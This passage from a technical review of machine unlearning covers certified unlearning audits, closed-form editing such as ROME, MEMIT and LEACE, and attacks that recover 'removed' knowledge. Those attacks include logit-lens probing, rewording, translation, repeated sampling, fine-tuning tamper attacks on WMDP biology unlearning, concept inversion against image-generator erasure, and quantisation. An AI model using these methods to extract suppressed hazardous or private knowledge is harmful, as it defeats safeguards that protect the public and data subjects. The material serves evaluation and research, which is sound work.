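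In one CIFAR-10 experiment, certified unlearning reduced accuracy almost to zero, and only ordinary fine-tuning restored it. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, the weight decay halved the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the direct contribution of the original weights had shrunk to about a billionth. Each step also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each of roughly 20,000 weights. Each noise vector had a length of about 35, while the original weights had a length of at most 20 after shrinking. Koloskova and colleagues describe the unlearned model as a new starting point for fine-tuning.

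This starting point is still better than a random one. Their small network reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. The savings were smaller in a more realistic test, in which they froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied unlearning only to a three-layer network on top of it. That network took 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20% accuracy in the same test, even at ε = 50.

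The noise is a bigger problem in larger networks because its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The same noise of 0.25 per weight would have a length of about 790 in a network with ten million weights. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method harder to scale.

### Rewinding the training run

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) uses weights that the provider saved partway through training. To delete an example, the provider restores those weights, trains from there on the retain set alone, and adds noise.

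The saved weights already contain some influence of the forget set, so the proof has to bound how far apart two training runs can drift when only one uses the forget set. A step of gradient descent can widen an existing gap by a factor that depends on the smoothness of the loss. If each step can widen the gap by 10%, 40 steps can multiply it by about 45, and 400 steps by more than 10¹⁶. The noise has to be large enough to mask this worst-case gap, even if the two runs would actually have stayed close.

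The proof allows non-convex losses, but the loss must be smooth, with a known smoothness constant. The proof also applies only when every training step uses the whole dataset, so each step takes a lot of computation. Sarmasarkar and colleagues implemented the method on CIFAR-100 with estimated constants. To keep the noise manageable, they trained for only 40 steps and rewound the last five. Before any unlearning, the network was only about 4% accurate, compared with 1% for random guessing.

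### Turning guesses into a limit on ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested certificates experimentally, along with methods that have none. For CIFAR-100, they reserved 4,500 images as candidates for deletion and repeated the following procedure:

1. Choose a random half of the candidates and train a network on them together with the retain set.
2. Unlearn that half.
3. Using only the outputs of the unlearned network, guess which candidates were in the chosen half.

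If the unlearning worked, every run should end with a network that looks as if it had trained only on the retain set, and the auditor's guesses should be no better than chance. The auditor first runs training and unlearning many times with known choices to learn what traces to look for, and fits normal curves to the scores, as U-LiRA does. The auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the data.

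The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the candidates form six batches. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. If the method satisfies a given ε with δ = 0, each unlearned network is within ε of the same reference, so any two are within 2ε of each other. The chance of naming the right three batches is then at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

At ε = 1 this is 28%. An auditor who was right half the time over very many runs could conclude that ε is at least ln(19)/2, or about 1.5. With fewer runs, the calculation reduces this lower bound to allow for luck, so that it exceeds the true ε at most 5% of the time.

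The audit has to repeat the whole training run, so it tests a method rather than the particular model a hospital has deployed. Each round of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour, even for a small network that was only 55% accurate.

### Results for methods without a valid certificate

For these methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues treated each CIFAR-100 image as its own batch and let the auditor skip the 1,500 most doubtful images. They used 50 runs to fit the curves and 10 to test the guesses. They drew the candidates at random or from classes that barely overlapped with the retain set. They also removed certain characters' dialogue from a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The table gives the lower bounds on ε, with ranges covering different settings.

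| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.42 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

These limits apply to a whole forget set of 2,250 images, not to each image. By the audit's formula, a limit of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses out of 3,000, and a limit of 80 to about 66%. A modest advantage on each image adds up to very strong evidence over thousands of images. So the results rule out any useful ε for the set as a whole, but they don't mean that an outsider could identify every patient with near certainty.

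The formula assumes δ = 0. Most certificates allow a small δ, but this difference can't explain the high limits. If a network never saw any of the candidates, only luck could make 71% of 3,000 guesses correct, and a δ of 0.00001 would add just 0.00001 to that negligible probability.

The Hessian-based method has a certificate, but the certificate's proof requires a convex loss. On random images, the method had the highest limit of all. It also damaged the network, reducing accuracy on the retain set to 69%, compared with 92–93% after fine-tuning or gradient ascent. Accuracy was 67% on the forget set and only 51% on new images, so the network still treated the deleted images much like training data. Five times as much noise reduced the limit to 28.5 and retain accuracy to 53%. Ten times as much reduced the limit to 0.20, but retain accuracy fell to 22%.

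The Hessian-based method did better with separate classes, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest this is because the retained images then share fewer features with the deleted ones. Fine-tuning and gradient ascent didn't follow this pattern. With separate classes, their limits were above 80, even though networks classified only about 3% of the deleted images correctly. It can therefore still be possible to tell which images a network trained on after it has lost nearly all its accuracy on the forget set.

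Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, also find that Hessian-based methods fail despite formal certificates, but they judge fine-tuning effective. They test for proof that a model is ignorant of the forget set, without needing retrained models. They report that fine-tuning can pass "even when the target data remain in the original dataset". By the standard of retraining, a model whose training still includes the data isn't free of its influence. The two audits therefore seem to disagree about fine-tuning because this one measures ignorance in the model's behaviour, while the other measures resemblance to a retrained model.

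For data removal, theory supports the harsher conclusion. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* shows that, in linear regression, fine-tuning can reach zero loss on the retain set without removing the influence of the forget set, just as b stays at 1 in the two-weight model.

### Why a low limit proves little

For certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six batches of 750 images, because the noise left too little evidence in any single image. They fitted curves from 50 runs for each of the 20 possible choices, then used 100 further runs to test the version of noisy fine-tuning that clips the weights. The lower limit was about zero whether the certificate gave ε = 1 or ε = 100,000.

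A certificate with ε = 100,000 guarantees nothing useful in practice, because it allows for a test that is wrong less than once in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The audit's result of zero doesn't make the guarantee stronger, because it shows only that this auditor's guesses were no better than chance.

The audit couldn't have refuted that certificate even with perfect guesses. If a method allowed the auditor a 97% chance of naming the right three batches in each run, the auditor would be right in all 100 runs about 5% of the time. At 97%, the formula gives ε ≈ 3.2, which is below the certificate's ε = 5. More batches would raise the largest ε the audit could detect, but each batch would contain less evidence, so the guesses would be harder to get right.

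A low limit therefore doesn't confirm a claim, although a high one refutes it. Gradient ascent scored 0.17 on Shakespeare even though it has no guarantee, and alternating descent and ascent scored zero in one setting on CIFAR-100. Rewind-to-delete also had low limits, but its network was 4% accurate and so had learned little that an auditor could find.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured how loose such audits are on simple convex problems, where the auditor could examine the weights directly and use 200,000 test samples. They applied the noisy Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues to a model with a single weight and a cubic loss, and output perturbation to a linear regression. For these problems, the most sensitive test gave the following lower limits:

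| Certified ε | Newton step, cubic loss | Output perturbation, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.2 |

The 10.2 is the highest value the audit could establish with 200,000 samples. Even under nearly ideal conditions, the audit recovered less than a third of a certified ε of 5 in one problem and about a seventeenth in the other.

Part of this gap comes from the proofs rather than the test. The certificate for the Newton step sets the noise according to the largest error the step could make. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed the cubic problem to bring the actual error as close to that limit as possible, but the error still reached only 22% of it. In a similar problem with logistic loss, the error reached about 0.003% of the limit, so the noise was far larger than necessary and the audit found nothing. They could separate the two causes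 because they could calculate the retrained weights exactly. Nobody can do that for a deep network, so when a certificate gives ε = 100,000 and an audit gives zero, the auditor can't tell how much of the difference comes from a cautious proof and how much from a weak test.

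## Does a closed-form edit remove a fact or only one route to it?

When a provider removes a fact from a language model, the auditor usually has no retrained model for comparison. If a man asks for the name of his town to be removed, the provider could only make such a model by finding every document that states or implies where he lives, then repeating the whole training run. Even then, the new model might still produce the town's name, just as Liu and colleagues' retrained models still produced many deleted passages.

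A closed-form edit calculates new weights that make the model give a different answer, without retraining it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) argue in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that editing may suit deletion requests better than data removal, because the problem is an unwanted answer to a harmless question. If the model is edited instead, the auditor's evidence has to come from tests that try to recover the deleted answer.

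### How ROME changes one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), a widely used editing method. ROME treats part of a layer as a store of keys and values. In each layer, the model multiplies a key vector k, which depends on the subject, such as the Space Needle, by a weight matrix W. The result, v = Wk, is the value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject, such as its location in Seattle.

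To choose a layer, they ran the model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the first run to see which ones brought the right answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

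ROME then makes the edit in three steps:

1. It places the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys. Call this average k₁.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. It calculates a new matrix W′ that sends k₁ to v₁ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

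Only the third step has a closed form. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. It now minimises the squared error ‖W′K − V‖² under the condition W′k₁ = v₁. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for that condition, setting the derivative to zero gives

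W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk₁ᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, with Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The condition W′k₁ = v₁ determines Λ. The change to W is rank one, meaning it is one column times one row. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

The same formula shows what happens to any other key k:

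W′k = Wk + s(v₁ − Wk₁), with s = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The number s measures how far k overlaps with the edited key. A key gets the whole change when s = 1 and none of it when s = 0. For the edit to work as intended, a reworded question about the man's town must produce a key with s close to 1, and questions about his neighbours must produce keys with s close to 0. The formula guarantees neither of these, only that k₁ gets its new value, and k₁ is an average that no actual question has to produce exactly.

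### Two keys to the same answer

Suppose a layer has

W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are keys to the old answer, which is the value (1, 0). The provider edits the first key so that it returns (0, 1), with C equal to the identity matrix. Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and

W′ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
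|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The edited key now returns exactly the new answer, but the second key still returns the old one. The third key, which might come from a reworded question, has s = 0.8 and now returns a mixture of the two answers, with the new one only slightly stronger.

The provider could also edit the second key, but only if it knew the key existed. Setting the top row of W to zero would remove the old answer for every key. However, if that answer is a town, the model would also lose the town for everyone else who lives there.

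Real models have separate routes of this kind. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If a provider edits only the association keyed to the man's name, the model may therefore still name him when asked about the town's residents.

### Spreading many edits over several layers

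MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands of facts at once. It replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared errors on old and new pairs together. The change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

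where the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current values, and C₀ is an estimate of KKᵀ multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. A larger C₀ protects old pairs more and moves the edited ones less. In the two-key example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5), so half of the old answer remains even on the route that the provider chose to edit.

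In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8. It first computes the vector that layer 8 should produce for each subject, then changes layer 3 to close about a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target. It recomputes the model's internal vectors, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and continues this way until layer 8 closes the rest. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of reworded ones. When Meng and colleagues instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, GPT-J gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the original questions.

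### What edit scores count

Those percentages measure whether the edit inserted the new answer. ROME's developers tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. On average, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 98 percentage points on the original prompts and 63 on the reworded ones.

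If the model gives the new town a probability of 50% and the real one 45%, the edit counts as a full success, but anyone who asks ten times has a 99.7% chance of seeing the real town at least once. The score also rewards confidence in a single false town, which removal wouldn't produce. A model that had never learned where the man lives would probably spread its guesses over many towns.

Stricter tests find much less success, even at inserting the new fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) edited models on questions they had answered wrongly, then scored them like ordinary question-answering systems. The editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of questions, far below earlier reports. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) notes that an edited model may begin with the new answer and then return to the old one as it continues writing. Its test therefore lets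 the model write up to 50 tokens, and the edit passes only if the new answer appears and the old one doesn't. This at least checks for the old fact, although its absence from one piece of text can't show that it would never appear.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated prompts. If an edit has taught a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should not complete "The Space Needle is not in" with "Paris". The study concludes that most of the apparent gains from editing come from shortcuts that push the model towards the target word whatever the sentence means. Such an edit hides the old answer in some contexts but gives little reason to think that the original fact has been removed from the model.

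### Getting deleted answers back

To test removal directly, Patil and colleagues took facts that GPT-J could already answer with a single token and edited each one so that the model answered "dummy" instead. They then gave an attacker a budget of B guesses and counted the attack as successful if any guess matched the original answer. A leak can do harm even when the answer is only one of several guesses, because an attacker may be able to check 20 answers in turn, as with passwords, or act on all of them at once, for instance by writing to 20 possible email addresses. The man in our example might also object if his town reliably appeared among 20 guesses.

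Two of the attacks need access to the weights and use the logit lens, which converts the internal vector at any layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. The head projection attack collects the most probable words from several layers. The probability delta attack collects the words whose probabilities rise or fall most between one layer and the next, because a deleted answer often becomes likely in the middle layers and then unlikely in the final ones. The third attack only requires querying the model. It uses another program to reword the question and samples several answers to each version.

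With 20 guesses, the logit-lens attacks recovered up to 38% of the facts that ROME had "deleted", and rewording recovered 29%. A single guess recovered 18%. On a second dataset, zsRE, head projection recovered 89% of the facts "deleted" by MEMIT. The usual edit scores did not reveal these failures. For ROME, the edits had achieved 99.6% of the largest possible increase in the probability of "dummy".

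Patil and colleagues also tried edits with other aims. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact facts each attack recovered from GPT-J within 20 guesses after a ROME edit.

| Aim of the edit | Head projection | Probability delta | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Make the old answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
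| Keep the old answer out of the top words in chosen layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Make the model uncertain in chosen layers | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Make the old answer improbable for reworded questions too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |

Edits that make a model give a specific false answer score well on CounterFact, but in this test someone with the weights could still recover nearly every original answer. Edits with the same aim worked better on zsRE, where the two logit-lens attacks recovered 21% and 45% of the original answers.

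Making the model uncertain in its middle layers nearly stopped both logit-lens attacks, including probability delta, which it was not designed to resist. But it had no effect on attacks that reworded the question, and it worked less well with MEMIT, where the logit-lens attacks still recovered 34% and 39% of the facts. Editing with reworded questions helped only when the attacker used exactly the same wordings. Stronger edits reduced recovery through rewording but lowered accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 points.

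These rates probably include some lucky guesses. If a question asks for someone's native language, a model that never learned the answer may still have it among its 20 likeliest words. To separate luck from leftover knowledge, Patil and colleagues would need to run the same attack on a model that had never learned the fact, a comparison that is rarely possible for facts. But they tried only three simple attacks. Someone with the weights could also train the model further, and someone without them could ask in another language.

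### Damage to other facts

Since an edit affects every key that overlaps with the edited one, it can also damage facts nobody asked to remove. A single ROME edit causes only mild damage of this kind. In Meng and colleagues' test on GPT-2 XL, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one for 78.1% of prompts about similar subjects before editing and 75.4% afterwards. They warn that zsRE checks for damage using unrelated facts, which is not a sensitive test because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

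The damage accumulates when requests arrive one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J repeatedly with facts from CounterFact. With both ROME and MEMIT, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily, and the model lost some of the earlier edits. A single bad ROME edit could also ruin the model. MEMIT was more robust to such failures and lost almost three times fewer earlier edits, though its edits succeeded less often. As with approximate unlearning, the provider would therefore have to repeat earlier tests after each new request.

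*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) applied ROME and MEMIT to a forget set of 80 questions and found that the results depended heavily on the number of separate edits. With 40 edits of two questions each, MEMIT scored 0 on one measure of how well the model still answered the forget set, but it also scored 0 on the retain set, so it had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to keep. With 16 edits of five questions each, it scored 0.05 on the forget set and 0.70 on the retain set. It scored only 0.04 on reworded forget questions, so an edit that covers several questions can carry over to new wordings.

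More recent methods are designed to limit the damage. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which uses several editors as unlearning baselines, describes how AlphaEdit keeps each change orthogonal to the knowledge it should preserve. In the formula, this holds s at zero for the protected keys. But if one of those keys also leads to the man's town, AlphaEdit preserves that route too.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit and another editor, WISE, are effective baselines for unlearning, especially for knowledge from pretraining, and excel at producing natural refusals. This may be enough for a provider that only wants its chatbot to stop naming the town. But a refusal is evidence of suppression, and Patil and colleagues' attacks show how much information can remain in a model whose answers look right.

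### LEACE and the limits of linear erasure

Closed-form methods can also come with a real proof of erasure, if the target is narrow enough. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from *LEACE* (2023), removes a concept such as a person's sex from the vectors that a network computes. It leaves the weights that produce those vectors unchanged. For a vector x, the result is

r(x) = x − M⁻¹PM(x − average x).

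M rescales the vectors so that their features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and M⁻¹ (or a pseudoinverse, if M has no inverse) undoes the rescaling. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that achieve the erasure, this one changes the vectors least on average.

After this step, women and men have the same average vector. A linear classifier predicts from a weighted sum of the features. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, its average loss on each group is at least its loss at that group's average vector. Since the groups share that vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, which is the same for everyone. The converse can also be proved, so if the averages differ, some linear classifier does better than any constant prediction.

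In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at identifying gender, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers with any set of weights, whereas ROME's covers only one chosen key.

A nonlinear classifier can still find the concept. Suppose one feature is 0 for men, −2 for half of the women and 2 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a classifier that ignores the sign identifies everyone correctly. Something similar happened when *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied LEACE to vectors from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model, and then trained a small neural network to recover the patient's sex. Given one woman and one man picked at random, the network ranked them correctly 99.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even a linear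 classifier reached 68.3%, perhaps because LEACE was fitted to individual records and the classifier used each patient's average.

The erasure was still useful. It reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between patients under 40 and a reference group from 0.167 to 0.054 when it used vectors from another model, BiomedCLIP. But it did not make membership inference less successful, so a hospital couldn't use it to meet a patient's request to remove the influence of her images.

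LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate r. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear classifier fitted to that same data performs at chance by construction, so the check provides no evidence about new patients. Using an influence function to verify its own estimate is circular in the same way.

He and colleagues found that erasure also falls short when the concept being erased is related to something the hospital wants to keep. In their X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. If patients with and without tubes had the same average vector within each diagnosis, their overall averages would still differ, because more of the tube patients have collapsed lungs. So an eraser that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave a difference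 within diagnoses. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Their closed-form version equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead, which preserves more of the diagnostic signal but means an attacker can still use the diagnosis to help predict the tube.

Researchers have tried to make erasure work against nonlinear classifiers too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) could block particular nonlinear classifiers, but the protection didn't transfer to others. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) combined LEACE with a learned projection and reduced a neural network's accuracy at identifying gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance. It also reduced accuracy at identifying profession from 80.0% to 65.5%.

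Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that complete erasure is possible if the new vectors are independent of the concept and the originals can be perfectly reconstructed from them given the concept. Their training procedure isn't guaranteed to meet those conditions, but it kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy near chance. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated, because a network could in principle encode a concept with something like a cipher.

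### Erasing concepts from image generators

The problem of the second key also arises in image generators. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the generator multiplies them by weight matrices in its cross-attention layers, which connect words to parts of the picture. A closed-form edit changes those matrices. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the edit as replacing the output for a target concept with the output for a guide concept, so a film star's name might produce the same result as "a person".

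An early method called TIME computes

W′ = (Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ + λW)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where each cᵢ is the vector for a target phrase, vᵢ is the output it should now give, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how strongly the edit preserves the old weights. This is MEMIT's formula with C₀ = λI. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) generalises it in a method called UCE, which adds a list of concepts to preserve. Later methods handle more concepts at once. MACE can erase up to 100, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it has to train an adapter for each one. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), EMCID scales to more than 1,000 changes.

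With TIME, any text vector orthogonal to all the edited ones gives exactly the same output as before. The edit therefore changes what the film star's name produces but not the part of the generator that draws faces. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) exploits this with a recovery test called concept inversion. The attacker collects pictures of the erased person, keeps the edited generator's weights fixed, and adjusts a new word vector until it makes the generator draw that person. The paper applied the test to UCE and other erasure methods. The targets included Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, whom the edited generators no longer drew when given their names.

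A successful inversion shows that the edited generator can still produce the person's likeness, which refutes any claim that it can't. It is weaker evidence that the weights still hold information about him from training, because the attacker's pictures also supply information through the new word vector. To separate these two sources, an auditor would have to run the same inversion, with the same pictures, on a generator trained without images of him.

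## Does removed knowledge stay removed in language models?

To remove more than a handful of facts from a language model, providers usually train it further instead of editing its layers one fact at a time. Some use gradient ascent and its variants, as with image classifiers. Others use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal vectors towards a random direction when the model processes text about the unwanted subject and keeps them unchanged on other text. Providers then measure the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule.

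### What a benchmark score counts

Much of this research relies on a few benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors. The developer fine-tunes a model on facts about them, then tries to make it unlearn some of those facts, so a model fine-tuned only on the rest can serve as the retrained model. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and measures how closely a model's continuations match the original text and how well the model answers questions about that text. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

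Suppose a model's accuracy on WMDP falls from 70% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The model may have lost the answers, or it may still contain them but have learned to choose something else whenever a question mentions viruses. We can't tell which from the score alone.

Scores can also mislead for simpler reasons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the longest option answers 46% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), the original model's answers about the three concepts to be forgotten scored only 0.06 to 0.11 for overlap with the expected text, so a score of 0 after unlearning is only a small drop.

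### Suppression in a model with one weight

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between suppression and removal with a model that has a single weight, θ, which is also its output. θ starts at 0, and each training step moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the current label. If that fraction is one half, a first example with a secret label of +1 or −1 moves θ to +0.5 or −0.5. Ten more examples with the label 0 then halve θ ten times, to about ±0.0005.

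The output is now almost exactly what a model that had never seen the secret would give, so a benchmark that measures error on the secret label would show almost no trace of it. But anyone who can inspect θ can read the label from its sign with certainty. A model retrained without the secret example would have θ = 0, and no test could recover the label from it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define information as removed when the mutual information between it and the final weights is zero. For example, if the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, an unlearning method has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the other year been correct. The one-weight model fails this condition because a different label would have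 reversed the sign.

If a fact is gone in this sense, no test can do better than guessing unless the test supplies the answer. Some test can do better than guessing when the fact is only suppressed, but the auditor may not have tried that test. Recovery tests, like audits of ε, can therefore refute a claim that a fact was removed but cannot confirm it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

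### Changing the question

The easiest recovery tests change only the prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to unlearn biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 of the resulting models. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and each had to work for any question so that it couldn't dictate an answer. Six others changed the model's weights or internal vectors. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the unlearning methods.

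| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The results in the last column rule out near-complete removal for every method except tamper attack resistance. This includes representation rerouting, which seems to have removed nearly everything when judged by prompts alone. The model trained with tamper attack resistance could hardly write, scoring 0.12 on a test of longer answers, against 0.78 for the original.

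Outsiders can't change the weights of a model that the provider keeps on its own servers, but they might find a prompt that recovers more than these five do. Fine-tuning can give an auditor a cautious estimate of what such a prompt might recover. In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. This still held for 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute applied its own unpublished prompts.

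Translation is another way to change a question while keeping its meaning. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into several languages and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They applied unlearning to the facts in one language, then asked the model about them in the others. Their method, UNLEARN, finds the part of the weights associated with the facts and subtracts it.

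TOFU's test compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models' scores came from the same distribution. A model passes if p is above 0.1. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Language of the questions | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
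| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, own script | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every version except the Hindi version in Devanagari script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in that version. Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the translations they sampled in each version, so translation errors probably don't explain the pattern.

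However, a low p-value shows only that the model differs from the reference, which could be due to damage as well as leftover knowledge. In the same study, gradient ascent destroyed Llama 3's general abilities and produced a p-value of about 10⁻²². Unlearning in English also reduced the model's general score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage may account for part of its failure in Hindi. Leftover knowledge is more plausible in light of another experiment. Lizzo and Heck found that removing a component of the weights shared by all the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a component specific to one language mainly affected that language. An auditor could distinguish leftover knowledge from damage by counting correct answers in each language and comparing the counts with those of a model that never learned the facts.

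### Asking many times

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so a repeated question can get a different answer. If the model gives the old answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, the chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. A benchmark that scores one answer per question will usually miss the old answer, but someone who spends an afternoon repeating the question will very likely find it.

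But some correct answers may be luck, as with the 20-guess attacks on edited models. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) planted a secret in a test model, suppressed it by editing, and then trained the model on material that didn't contain the secret. The secret's probability stayed below 0.0026. At a probability of 0.0026, a thousand attempts would produce the secret at least once 93% of the time. But in a control model that started from random weights, the probability reached 0.016, so the control could have produced the secret even more often. Repeated sampling is evidence of leftover knowledge only if the tested model gives the answer more often than a model that never learned it.

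### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise language models to save memory, rounding every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With 4 bits per weight there are 16 values, and with 8 bits there are 256. Quantisation isn't meant to change the knowledge stored in the model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can undo unlearning. To avoid damaging the model, most unlearning methods change each weight very little, and rounding can erase these changes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so that the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. The 8-bit values are only 0.00625 apart, so the two weights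 round to 0.3125 and 0.33125 and most of the change survives.

The table gives the results for the Harry Potter novels. The scores measure how closely the model's continuations matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | 13.6 |
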